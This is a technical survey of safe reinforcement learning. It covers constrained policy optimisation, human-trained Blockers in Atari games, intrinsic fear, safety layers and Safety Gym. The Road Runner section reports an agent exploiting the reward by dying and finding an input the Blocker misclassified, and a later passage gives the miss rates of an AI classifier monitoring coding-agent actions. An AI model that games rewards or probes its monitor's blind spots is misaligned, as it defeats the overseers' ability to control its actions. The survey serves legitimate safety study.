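The experiments used three simulated bodies: a point that slides around a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the agent earns reward for running around a large circle, of radius 10 or 15, but the safe zone is a strip only 5 or 6 units wide through the middle. Each step outside the strip incurs a cost of 1. There are no physical walls, so crossing the boundary has no effect except the cost. In the Gather task, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The ant also loses 10 if it falls over.

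| Task | Steps per episode | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, point | 50–65 | 5 |
| Circle, ant | 500 | 10 |
| Circle, humanoid | 1,000 | 10 |
| Gather, point | 15 | 0.1 |
| Gather, ant | 500 | 0.2 |

Plain TRPO exceeded the cost limit in every task, which confirmed that the most rewarding behaviour was unsafe. CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five, and in the two point tasks its cost settled almost exactly at the limit. The paper presents these results as learning curves, averaged over 5 training runs for the point and 10 for the other bodies, and gives few final figures. Except in the point version of Gather, the curves show the cost with the predictor's margin included, so the true cost was lower. Without the margin, CPO still came close to meeting the limit in the two ant tasks where the researchers tested this.

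"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with the Lagrangian method, also called the primal-dual method, using the same trust region and margin for both. The Lagrangian method usually met the budget in the end but repeatedly overshot or overcorrected on the way. In the ant version of Circle, it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then spiked because the penalty that had been adequate while the ant was slow was now too small. Starting with a penalty of 1,000 kept the point agent within its budget but could substantially reduce its reward.

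Fixed penalties did worse. In the Circle task, the ant maximised its reward but incurred very high costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward when the penalty was 5.

The most important comparison, with the primal-dual method, is less secure than it looks from the curves. The researchers kept that method's rate of adjustment constant and tried only two values for it. In 2019, Ray and colleagues found that CPO failed to meet the limit on nearly all of Safety Gym's tasks, while Lagrangian methods mostly succeeded, although their tests left out CPO's failure predictor. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) presented the original experiments again and concluded more cautiously that the comparisons suggested an edge for CPO but that "the story is complicated".

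### Later versions, and CPO as a baseline

Much of the follow-up work kept the trust region and changed how the algorithm handles the budget. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) objected that CPO's recovery step can slow learning because it does nothing to improve the reward. Each update of their algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step that ignores the budget, then moves to the nearest policy predicted to meet it. For updates that start within the budget, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. They also proved a bound for updates that start over budget, which gets looser as the overspend grows.

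Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks. They reported about 3.5 times less constraint violation and 15% more reward on average than earlier methods. For the same gain in reward, PCPO had 66 times less violation than CPO in the point version of Circle and 15 times less in the point version of Gather. These gaps are surprising because CPO's 2017 curves for those two tasks lay almost exactly on the limit. One possible reason is that the new experiments set δ to 0.0001, a hundredth of the earlier value, which makes each of CPO's recovery steps about ten times shorter.

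CPO was still a standard baseline in 2026. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared a new Lagrangian-style algorithm with CPO and ten other methods on simulated robots, with a cost limit of 25. On the ant and humanoid running tasks, CPO's average cost late in training was 19.6 and 18.3, and its reward was about 5% lower than the new algorithm's. On the four navigation tasks, where the robot has to avoid unsafe regions or objects, CPO's cost was 25.0 on one and above the limit on the other three, at 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3.

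The same comparison included C-TRPO, a 2025 algorithm derived from CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. It also exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, with costs between 28.3 and 34.8. An algorithm that excludes unsafe policies from its calculations can still exceed the limit if its cost estimates are wrong.

In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) raise another objection to CPO and other methods that limit expected cost, one that better estimates would not resolve. Total expected cost does not directly show whether the agent can stay safe from its current state. A car going too fast to stop before a wall has not yet incurred any cost, but it can no longer avoid a crash.

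## Human Intervention RL: blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

A cost budget limits average cost, and someone has to write the cost function before training starts. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) set the stricter goal of having an agent learn a task without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car learning to drive, for example, may go too slowly at first but may never hit a pedestrian. The overseer applies this definition by watching the agent and blocking such actions, so nobody has to write it in code.

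Human Intervention RL (HIRL) starts with a human who blocks the agent's catastrophic actions, much like the safety driver in a self-driving car, and then trains a neural network to take over that job. Researchers tested it on three Atari games, simple video games commonly used to test deep RL.

### From a human overseer to a Blocker

At each step, a human overseer sees the agent's proposed action before it reaches the game. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. Otherwise, the action goes through. The software stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer blocked it.

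In the experiments, the human oversight phase lasted about 4.5 hours. Saunders and Sastry watched the game themselves, with it slowed down so that they could keep up. They then paused the game and used the labels to train the Blocker, a neural network that takes the screen and the proposed action as input and predicts whether the human would have blocked that action. The Blocker then permanently replaced the human, and the game ran at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

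The Blocker stays in place no matter how skilled the agent becomes. It is separate from the agent's learning algorithm, so researchers can train it once and reuse it with other agents.

Ideally the Blocker would also learn from the human which safe action to substitute, but Saunders and colleagues used a different, simpler rule for each game. In Pong, for example, the replacement was always "up". This changes the game for the agent, which now moves the paddle up and loses points when it presses "down" near the bottom of the screen. The researchers saw no sign that this slowed learning, although some learning algorithms do learn to resist being overridden.

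### Where to set the threshold

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. A low threshold makes the Blocker stop and penalise some harmless actions, while a high one lets some catastrophic actions through. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, which may keep the agent from learning much, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the game.

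It is hard to know whether the final threshold is low enough, because the evidence comes from labelled examples and few of those are catastrophes. The Pong overseers recorded only 120. A Blocker that misses 2.5% of all catastrophes would still catch all 120 in a test of that size about one time in twenty. The examples also come from an agent at the start of training, and a skilled agent may reach situations that a beginner never does. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this shift and suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of labelling.

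The Atari experiments included only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the overseer can prevent at the last moment. This made the problem easier. If the Pong paddle is about to enter a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, for example, moving it up is enough. But it is often too late to prevent a lost point just before the ball gets past the paddle, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer who wanted to prevent lost points would have to be good at Pong, and the Blocker would have to learn from examples to recognize such mistakes equally early.

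Driving involves both kinds of catastrophe. A car drifting out of its lane can steer back, but blocking one action cannot prevent a crash if the car is already going too fast to stop. Saunders and colleagues expected HIRL to be more useful for the first kind, which is locally avoidable.

### Results in the three games

Losing at an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers simply declared certain outcomes catastrophic.

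| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

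Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, HIRL reduced the number to zero, and the agents still learned to play well.

Saunders and colleagues also tried the Pong Blocker on agents it had not been trained with. These included variants of A3C, the deep RL algorithm they had used to collect the labels, and an agent that used a different algorithm. The hardest test was an agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents still mastered the game. The result is impressive, but the catastrophe is about as simple as one can be, since the Blocker only had to recognise when a paddle near the bottom of the screen was about to move down.

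### How the first Road Runner Blocker failed

In Road Runner, the player is a bird that eats seed for points while a coyote chases it. On Level 1 the bird can easily stay alive by running away. But an agent can score more by letting the bird die at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1 instead of moving on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that deep RL agents found this exploit. The reward therefore encouraged the deaths that the Blocker had to prevent.

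An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the training run, apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still preventing the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The bird looks different at the top of the screen than it does elsewhere, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger.

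The agent could do this without any information about the Blocker. It acted partly at random, and when a fatal move got through and earned points, training made that move more likely. Saunders and colleagues describe this process as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong. This makes the Blocker's rare errors much more dangerous, because an agent that earns points by dying will keep exploiting an error that it might otherwise have triggered only once in millions of frames.

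The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in their labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from human error during a few hours of oversight. The table shows the result for the corrected Blocker, a fiftyfold improvement on no oversight. The goal was zero deaths, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames.

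The three-page conference version, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), leaves out Road Runner and is more optimistic, perhaps only because it is short.

### Why a penalty alone did not work

HIRL both blocks catastrophic actions and penalises them. To find out whether the penalty alone would be enough, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalised but not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. A large penalty was impossible in Space Invaders because the algorithm they used there clipped every reward to +1 or −1. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

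The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. Once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, it stops producing examples of them and trains only on safe play. Eventually its network rates the catastrophic action as acceptable again. The agent tries it, is penalized and relearns to avoid it, and the cycle repeats. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named this problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push the same boulder uphill forever. They give the example of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to relearn to avoid them.

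In Pong, Saunders and colleagues tested whether the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions because of forgetting or because of randomness in how it chose actions. A3C chooses actions at random, according to probabilities that its network calculates, so even a well-trained agent will occasionally pick a very unlikely action. They counted the catastrophic actions that a HIRL agent attempted and the Blocker stopped. They removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and stopped the learning by setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, to zero.

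| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning raised the rate of attempted catastrophic actions from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13, probably because an agent that always takes its top choice will repeat a catastrophic action whenever it ranks that action highest. Stopping only the learning cut the rate by three quarters, and making both changes eliminated the attempts.

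The probability the network gave to a catastrophic action also kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3 long after the agent had mastered Pong. This is strong evidence that continued training causes the relapses, but slightly weaker evidence that forgetting in particular does, because a learning rate of zero would also stop any other kind of drift.

### Intrinsic fear as a cure for forgetting

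Lipton and colleagues showed the same relapse in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. In Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and moves one small step left or right each turn. The reward is the player's height, but a player who goes too far right falls off the edge. The best policy is to go right below a certain height and left above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network for Q-learning, quickly learned a good policy, but as training continued it ended up always going right.

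Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts how likely the current state is to lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states just before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states in a safe buffer. It trains the fear network on equal numbers of examples from the two. Since catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep all of them, so the fear network keeps training on old catastrophes long after the agent has stopped causing new ones. The algorithm then multiplies the predicted danger by a constant, the fear factor, and subtracts the result from the value that the DQN learns to assign to an action. Achiam and colleagues' failure predictor for CPO uses a similar idea.

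Training an agent with intrinsic fear may reduce the reward it earns. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear network is accurate. If the best policy is in danger at most 1% of the time and the fear factor is 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.005 in average reward per step. With the fear factor of 40 that they used for Adventure Seeker, the same calculation allows a loss of up to 0.4, a large part of the possible reward. The theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes.

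In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance depended heavily on the fear radius. With a radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear network predicted danger only for the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 gave the agent time to react. Intrinsic fear can therefore help with some catastrophes that can't be avoided at the last moment, a kind the HIRL experiments left out.

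Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the reward in all three. In Asteroids it also reduced the number of catastrophes, but in Seaquest the agents died about as often as without it. The researchers suggest that the rewards in Seaquest may have outweighed the loss of a life, which would make this a milder version of the Road Runner problem.

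Intrinsic fear needs no human overseer, only a way to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. But because it learns from catastrophes the agent has caused, it can't prevent the first one. It may stop the agent from repeating a catastrophe indefinitely, though it only discourages dangerous actions and doesn't block them.

### The cost of the overseer's time

HIRL can prevent the first catastrophe if a human is watching when the agent attempts it. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes with the formula

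C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a human needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The safer an agent is to begin with, the longer it takes to collect examples of what it must not do. Pong took little human time because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes so often. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone and attempted to enter it only once in roughly 100,000 observations. If the overseers had started with an agent this careful, they would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of round-the-clock work, to teach the Blocker one simple rule. That is nearly a year of daily eight-hour shifts. Even at a tenth of a second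 per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the limit for a human, it would take two weeks around the clock.

In Space Invaders, too, when the overseers blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it learned to stay in the far left corner, where it received no penalty. It then stayed away from the other two barriers for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right, which is easy in a video game but may not be in a factory.

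Some catastrophes can happen only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, the agent can die by walking off a ledge. Deep RL agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would require a year or more of human time. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years of continuous work. They concluded that their implementation of HIRL would not scale even to other Atari games.

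The scheme also requires an environment slow enough for a person to step in, which researchers can arrange in a game but not in a car. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), an interview about the paper, Saunders says that even safety drivers can find it difficult to notice a problem and react in time. One use suggested in the interview is a chatbot, whose replies a human could check before anyone sees them.

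### Proposed remedies and later attempts

Several remedies that Saunders and colleagues propose would reduce a term in the formula. A Blocker that learned from fewer examples would need a smaller N. Overseers might help by explaining why an action is catastrophic instead of only blocking it, although this would make each label slower. An agent that sought out catastrophes early on, while a human was there to block them, would reduce ρ. An agent that learned faster would reach the dangerous parts of the game sooner, but it would also learn to avoid them sooner, which would leave fewer examples for the Blocker. Faster learning could therefore either reduce or increase the human time.

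The overseer could also take breaks. In Montezuma's Revenge, a human might leave while the agent is in familiar rooms and come back when it is about to enter a new one. This requires a system that recognises unfamiliar situations and never overlooks a new kind of catastrophe, which is in effect the standard that the Road Runner Blocker failed to meet. Where the environment allows delays, the human doesn't have to be on standby. The system can block any action that seems to lead somewhere new and send it to a human to review later.

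Their final suggestion is model-based RL, in which the agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions. Such an agent could reject an action it has never tried, just as chemists avoid some chemicals that nobody has ever been exposed to.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a model-based agent with a Blocker in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to cross an island without entering the water. During training, an ordinary agent entered the water 188 times without a Blocker and 157 times with one. An agent that began with a learned model entered it 100 times without a Blocker and 22 times with one.

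The better agent also produced better training data. After 1,000 steps of human labelling, its Blocker caught every dangerous action in a separate test, while the ordinary agent's Blocker caught 96%. The better agent's Blocker still failed to prevent those 22 catastrophes, presumably because the test examples did not cover everything the agent later did, even in a world this small.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used a learned model of the environment for the dangerous part of learning. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying not to fall off its edge. The model, a neural network, learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. Over another 10 hours, a human scored video clips generated by the model, giving low scores to those that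 came close to the edge. The agent then planned its actions using the model and the scores.

The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary RL, and the contractors accounted for most of them. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall in it and repeated the procedure, the final agent was about as safe as before. This supports the comparison with chemists, at least for plainly visible dangers. The process took 170 hours of human work, and the agent collected an average of two of the three apples in the arena.

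According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), robots that learn in the real world with human help still mostly depend on an operator to watch them and decide when to step in. Its method gives those decisions to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps the human as a backup.

Anthropic, an AI company, now uses something close to a Blocker in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews potentially harmful actions before they run, so the user doesn't have to approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower check reconsidered everything the first had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%, measured on only 52 real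 cases. Human reviewers may do much worse. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among their routine requests. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than real users to be careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

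## The safety layer: correcting each action before it is carried out

The human-trained Blocker only had to accept or reject moves from the short list that an Atari joystick allows. A robot arm or a cooling plant has infinitely many possible actions, because torques and flow rates are continuous. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) added a safety layer to the policy. This final calculation replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one, a correction called action projection. They aimed for no violations of the safety limits during learning. These limits apply at every step to quantities that sensors already measure, such as the temperature in a data centre or a vehicle's distance from an obstacle.

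### Learning what each action does to the measured quantity

The method starts with logged data, in which each entry records a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. From these, a neural network g learns how strongly each component of the action changes the measured quantity. The prediction is

next value ≈ c + g·a,

where c is the current value and a is the action. The prediction is a straight-line function of the action, but the slopes in g can depend on the state in complicated ways.

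Dalal and colleagues chose single-step predictions partly because of the data companies have. Human operators and elaborate software run most industrial plants, and nobody can write down their behaviour as a policy. Many methods for learning from logs require such a policy. To show that their method did not need one, they trained g on purely random actions from 1,000 episodes per task, and a network with ten hidden units was enough.

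### The nearest safe action

Suppose the policy proposes an action μ, and the measured quantity has to stay at or below C. The safety layer looks for the action a that

minimises ½‖a − μ‖²

subject to c + g·a ≤ C.

If μ already satisfies the constraint, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the nearest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there is directly against g, so a = μ − λg for some positive λ. Putting this into c + g·a = C gives

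λ = (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g).

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would overshoot the limit. When it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero.

Suppose a data centre is at 24 °C and has a limit of 25 °C. The agent saves energy by cutting fan speed and water flow. Cutting fan speed by one unit raises the temperature by 2 degrees over the next step, and cutting water flow by one unit raises it by 1 degree, so g = (2, 1). If the policy proposes cutting both by one unit, the predicted temperature is 27 °C, which is 2 degrees over the limit. Then λ = 2/5 = 0.4, and the corrected action is (1, 1) − 0.4 × (2, 1) = (0.2, 0.6). This brings the predicted temperature down to the 25 °C limit. The correction changes fan speed more than water flow because fan speed has a larger effect on temperature.

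With several limits, the layer computes λ for each one and applies only the largest correction. This is right if at most one limit binds at a time, but it can fail in a corner. Suppose a robot is one metre from both the wall on its right and the wall ahead, and its policy proposes moving three metres right and two metres forward. The layer corrects only the larger overshoot, cutting the rightward movement to one metre, so the robot still drives into the wall ahead. Dalal and colleagues found that corners caused no trouble in their experiments. They also suggest replacing the separate limits with a single limit on the distance to the nearer wall. A general optimisation program could handle all the limits together, but it would have to run at every step, whereas the formula takes three lines of code.

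### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

The experiments used four simulated tasks. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the agent sets the velocity of a ball to follow a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. The ball must stay inside an interval of length 1 or a cube with sides of length 1, and the layer starts correcting when the ball comes within 0.1 of the edge. In the two Spaceship tasks, the agent controls thrust, so the ship keeps some of its speed from one step to the next. The agent earns 1,000 points for reaching a target and nothing otherwise. The ship flies between two parallel walls in Corridor and inside a diamond of four walls in Arena, and the layer starts correcting within 0.05 of a wall. In every task, crossing the edge or touching a wall ends the episode.

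Dalal and colleagues added the layer to Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an RL algorithm whose network outputs one definite action for each state. They compared it with DDPG alone and with DDPG plus a penalty for coming too close to the boundary. They tried six distances between 0.08 and 0.23 for the penalty and kept the best for each task.

| Task | DDPG alone | With a penalty | With the safety layer |
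|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-1D | Reasonable return | Better return | Highest return, no violations |
| Ball-3D | Reasonable return only in the best runs | Better return | Highest return, no violations |
| Both Spaceship tasks | Did not learn the task | Very negative return | Learned quickly, no violations |

The layer had no violations in any of its 10 runs on each task. With penalties, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every distance tried, and no distance was consistently best. The paper shows the returns and the other violation counts only as curves.

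The result is striking, but the tasks favour the layer because hitting a wall ends the episode, so an agent that never hits one has much more time to find the target. The researchers tuned the distance at which the penalty applied but not its size. They did not test a Lagrangian method or CPO, and they considered CPO unsuitable because it limits cost only on average. They plotted violations from a separate evaluation episode after each training episode, though they report that the agent never violated the constraints during training either.

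The safety layer did less well in later tests on other robots. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe RL, found that it failed to learn safe policies in most tasks. Constraint violations rose considerably with a simulated ant, whose movements fit a linear approximation poorly.

### The data and the sensors

Each random episode used to train g ended when the agent crossed a limit, which does no harm in a simulator. Dalal and colleagues compare this to industrial systems in which a backup controller takes over at a conservative threshold, before the real danger point. Random data may be safe to collect on such systems, but without a backup controller the method needs the same kind of exploration it is supposed to make safe.

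Ordinary operating logs may not be a good substitute. When the researchers repeated one random action throughout each episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, g became more accurate on its test data but the safety layer performed worse. Logs from cautious operators who rarely vary their actions could cause the same problem.

The layer also needs a sensor that can measure the danger. A data centre has thermometers to detect overheating, but a household robot has no instrument that measures how close a glass is to spilling.

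### A truck that cannot stop in one step

As in the Atari experiments, correcting a single action is enough only if the harm can still be avoided at the last moment. Suppose a truck is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The safety layer acts ten times a second and has to keep the truck at least one metre from the wall.

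Even if the layer predicts the next distance perfectly, it reacts far too late. The truck covers two metres per step. At five metres from the wall, the next distance will be three metres, so the layer does nothing. At three metres, the next distance will be one metre, which is still allowed. At one metre, the layer intervenes, but the correction it computes is braking 80 times as hard as the truck can manage. Full braking shortens the next move by 2.5 centimetres, and the truck hits the wall at 19.7 metres per second.

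The actual model would do worse, because it predicts that the measured quantity stays the same when the action is zero. That is true of the ball, whose velocity is the action, but not of a coasting truck or spaceship. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some slack in the limit and physical systems in which actions have fairly short-term consequences. In the Spaceship tasks, the buffer and the damping in the simulation presumably made up for the error.

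A limit of 41 metres would have stopped this truck in time, but it would also needlessly keep a truck far from the wall when it is moving at one metre per second and can stop in ten centimetres. It would be better to limit the distance to the wall minus the current stopping distance. Full braking keeps that quantity constant, so a one-step check would be enough. But calculating it requires knowing how the truck brakes.

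### Shields and Lyapunov functions

Methods that plan for recovery identify the states from which the agent can still stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield before learning starts, from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model allows, and the shield blocks any action after which the agent could be forced to break the rule. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, and a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a second must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. It would also brake the truck in time, given a model of its brakes. The safety guarantee holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm, but only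 if the model covers everything the environment can do.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, combined the safety layer with a budget for total cost. Their method uses a Lyapunov function to give each state an allowance for future cost. An action is acceptable if its immediate cost plus the expected discounted allowance of the next state is no more than the current allowance. If every action passes this test, the expected total cost cannot exceed the starting allowance, which is set within the budget. The correction has the same closed form as before, but now accounts for delayed harm. The method needs an initial policy that meets the budget and has to estimate future costs from experience. In a simulated navigation task, every algorithm they tested, including their own, ended up over the limit. They blamed approximation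 errors, randomness and a limit that may have been too strict. One of their policies then drove a real robot 500 metres around an office, avoiding people and obstacles, and sometimes stayed put when it found no clear path.

Predicting a few steps ahead with a learned model is a compromise between these approaches and the original layer. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, allow an action only if their model predicts that some sequence of later actions will keep the agent safe for a set number of steps. Across ten tasks, their method had 89% fewer violations on average than CPO. On one obstacle course it had 2 violations against CPO's 708, but on another it still had 1,861. Its linear model is accurate only near the current state, which limits how far ahead the method can predict.

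### Action correction in 2025 and 2026

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) kept the one-constraint formula but replaced the sensor reading with a learned prediction of whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over a longer period. In simulation, with random pushes and uneven ground, the robot fell less often than one with a learned one-step filter. Looking half a second ahead worked best. At a full second, the predictions were harder to learn and often too cautious. The method uses several predictors and weakens the correction when they disagree, which seems risky, although it also gives more weight to the pessimistic ones.

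*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a filter's safety depends on how well it predicts the consequences of an action. A filter that validly checked each action by simulating what would follow allowed no violations on two navigation tasks, and the agent earned at least as much reward as agents trained with other methods. A filter that used a learned estimate instead of simulation allowed some violations.

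To handle several limits at once, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the formula with an optimisation step built into the policy network. The constraints in this step are designed to confine the agent to states from which a backup controller can keep it safe.

Correcting actions can also make learning harder. In the data centre example, the layer turns both (1, 1) and (3, 2) into (0.2, 0.6). Both proposals earn the same reward, so the agent gets no sign that one was much further from safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A common remedy is to penalise the agent in proportion to the size of the correction. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) combined such a penalty with filtering and safe starting positions for a small quadrotor. Violations during training fell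 from 47.7% with standard training to 2.7% at the best setting.

Other researchers have dropped the requirement for a sensor. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise failures from camera images, using the internal representation of a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next. The filter then uses the world model to predict which actions lead to failure. This could cover hazards such as spills, but a mistaken world model can make the filter overconfident. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes the filter more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been wrong. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that even a proof that the filter is safe inside the world model does not automatically apply to the real robot.

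Collecting the data safely has proved harder. Ju and colleagues train their predictors on simulated falls and keep replaying old falls, as the intrinsic fear method does. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) learns its correction for Safety Gym from 100,000 examples collected by an agent acting at random, about half of which are unsafe.

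## Safety Gym: OpenAI's benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning

By 2019 researchers could choose between Lagrangian methods, CPO, Blockers and safety layers, but it was hard to tell which worked best because papers used different tasks and scoring methods. The only earlier standard test of safe exploration was a single small grid. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, gave researchers a common set of simulated robots, tasks and hazards.

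### The island gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presented nine toy environments covering eight safety problems. In the safe exploration environment, the agent is a robot that has to cross an island to reach a goal. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. Stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step, the agent also receives its distance to the nearest water, counted in moves. It is supposed to keep this distance above zero from the start of training.

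Knowing the distance to the water is a substantial help. If the distance is two or more, no single move can reach the water, so an agent that used this information would need to be careful only when next to it.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep RL agents, A2C (a relative of the A3C algorithm from the Pong experiments) and Rainbow (an extension of DQN), for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Neither had a mechanism for handling a side constraint, so neither used the distance to the water. Rainbow also explored by epsilon-greedy selection. Its share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 steps, so about half of its moves in that period were random.

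The experiment confirmed that ordinary agents explore unsafely even when they have the information to avoid it. The researchers tested no methods designed for safety, so the results can't be used to rank such methods. As next steps, they proposed more complex environments, such as 3D worlds with physics. They also warned that a test suite can reveal problems but can't prove there are none.

### Three robots in a cluttered arena

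Safety Gym is built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. A robot moves around a flat arena full of obstacles, which it detects with a simplified form of lidar (distance sensing by laser). The benchmark includes three robots. Point has one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random movements would usually keep it upright and carry it some distance.

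Each of the three robots can attempt three tasks, and each task has three levels. Level 0 has nothing unsafe in it, so researchers can use it to check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. The other two levels add up to 18 constrained environments across all robots and tasks.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: drive to a series of places | Hazards, plus one vase that the robot may hit without cost | More hazards, and vases that count |
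| Button: press whichever button lights up | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push: push a box to a series of places | Hazards, plus one pillar that the robot may hit without cost | More hazards, and pillars that count |

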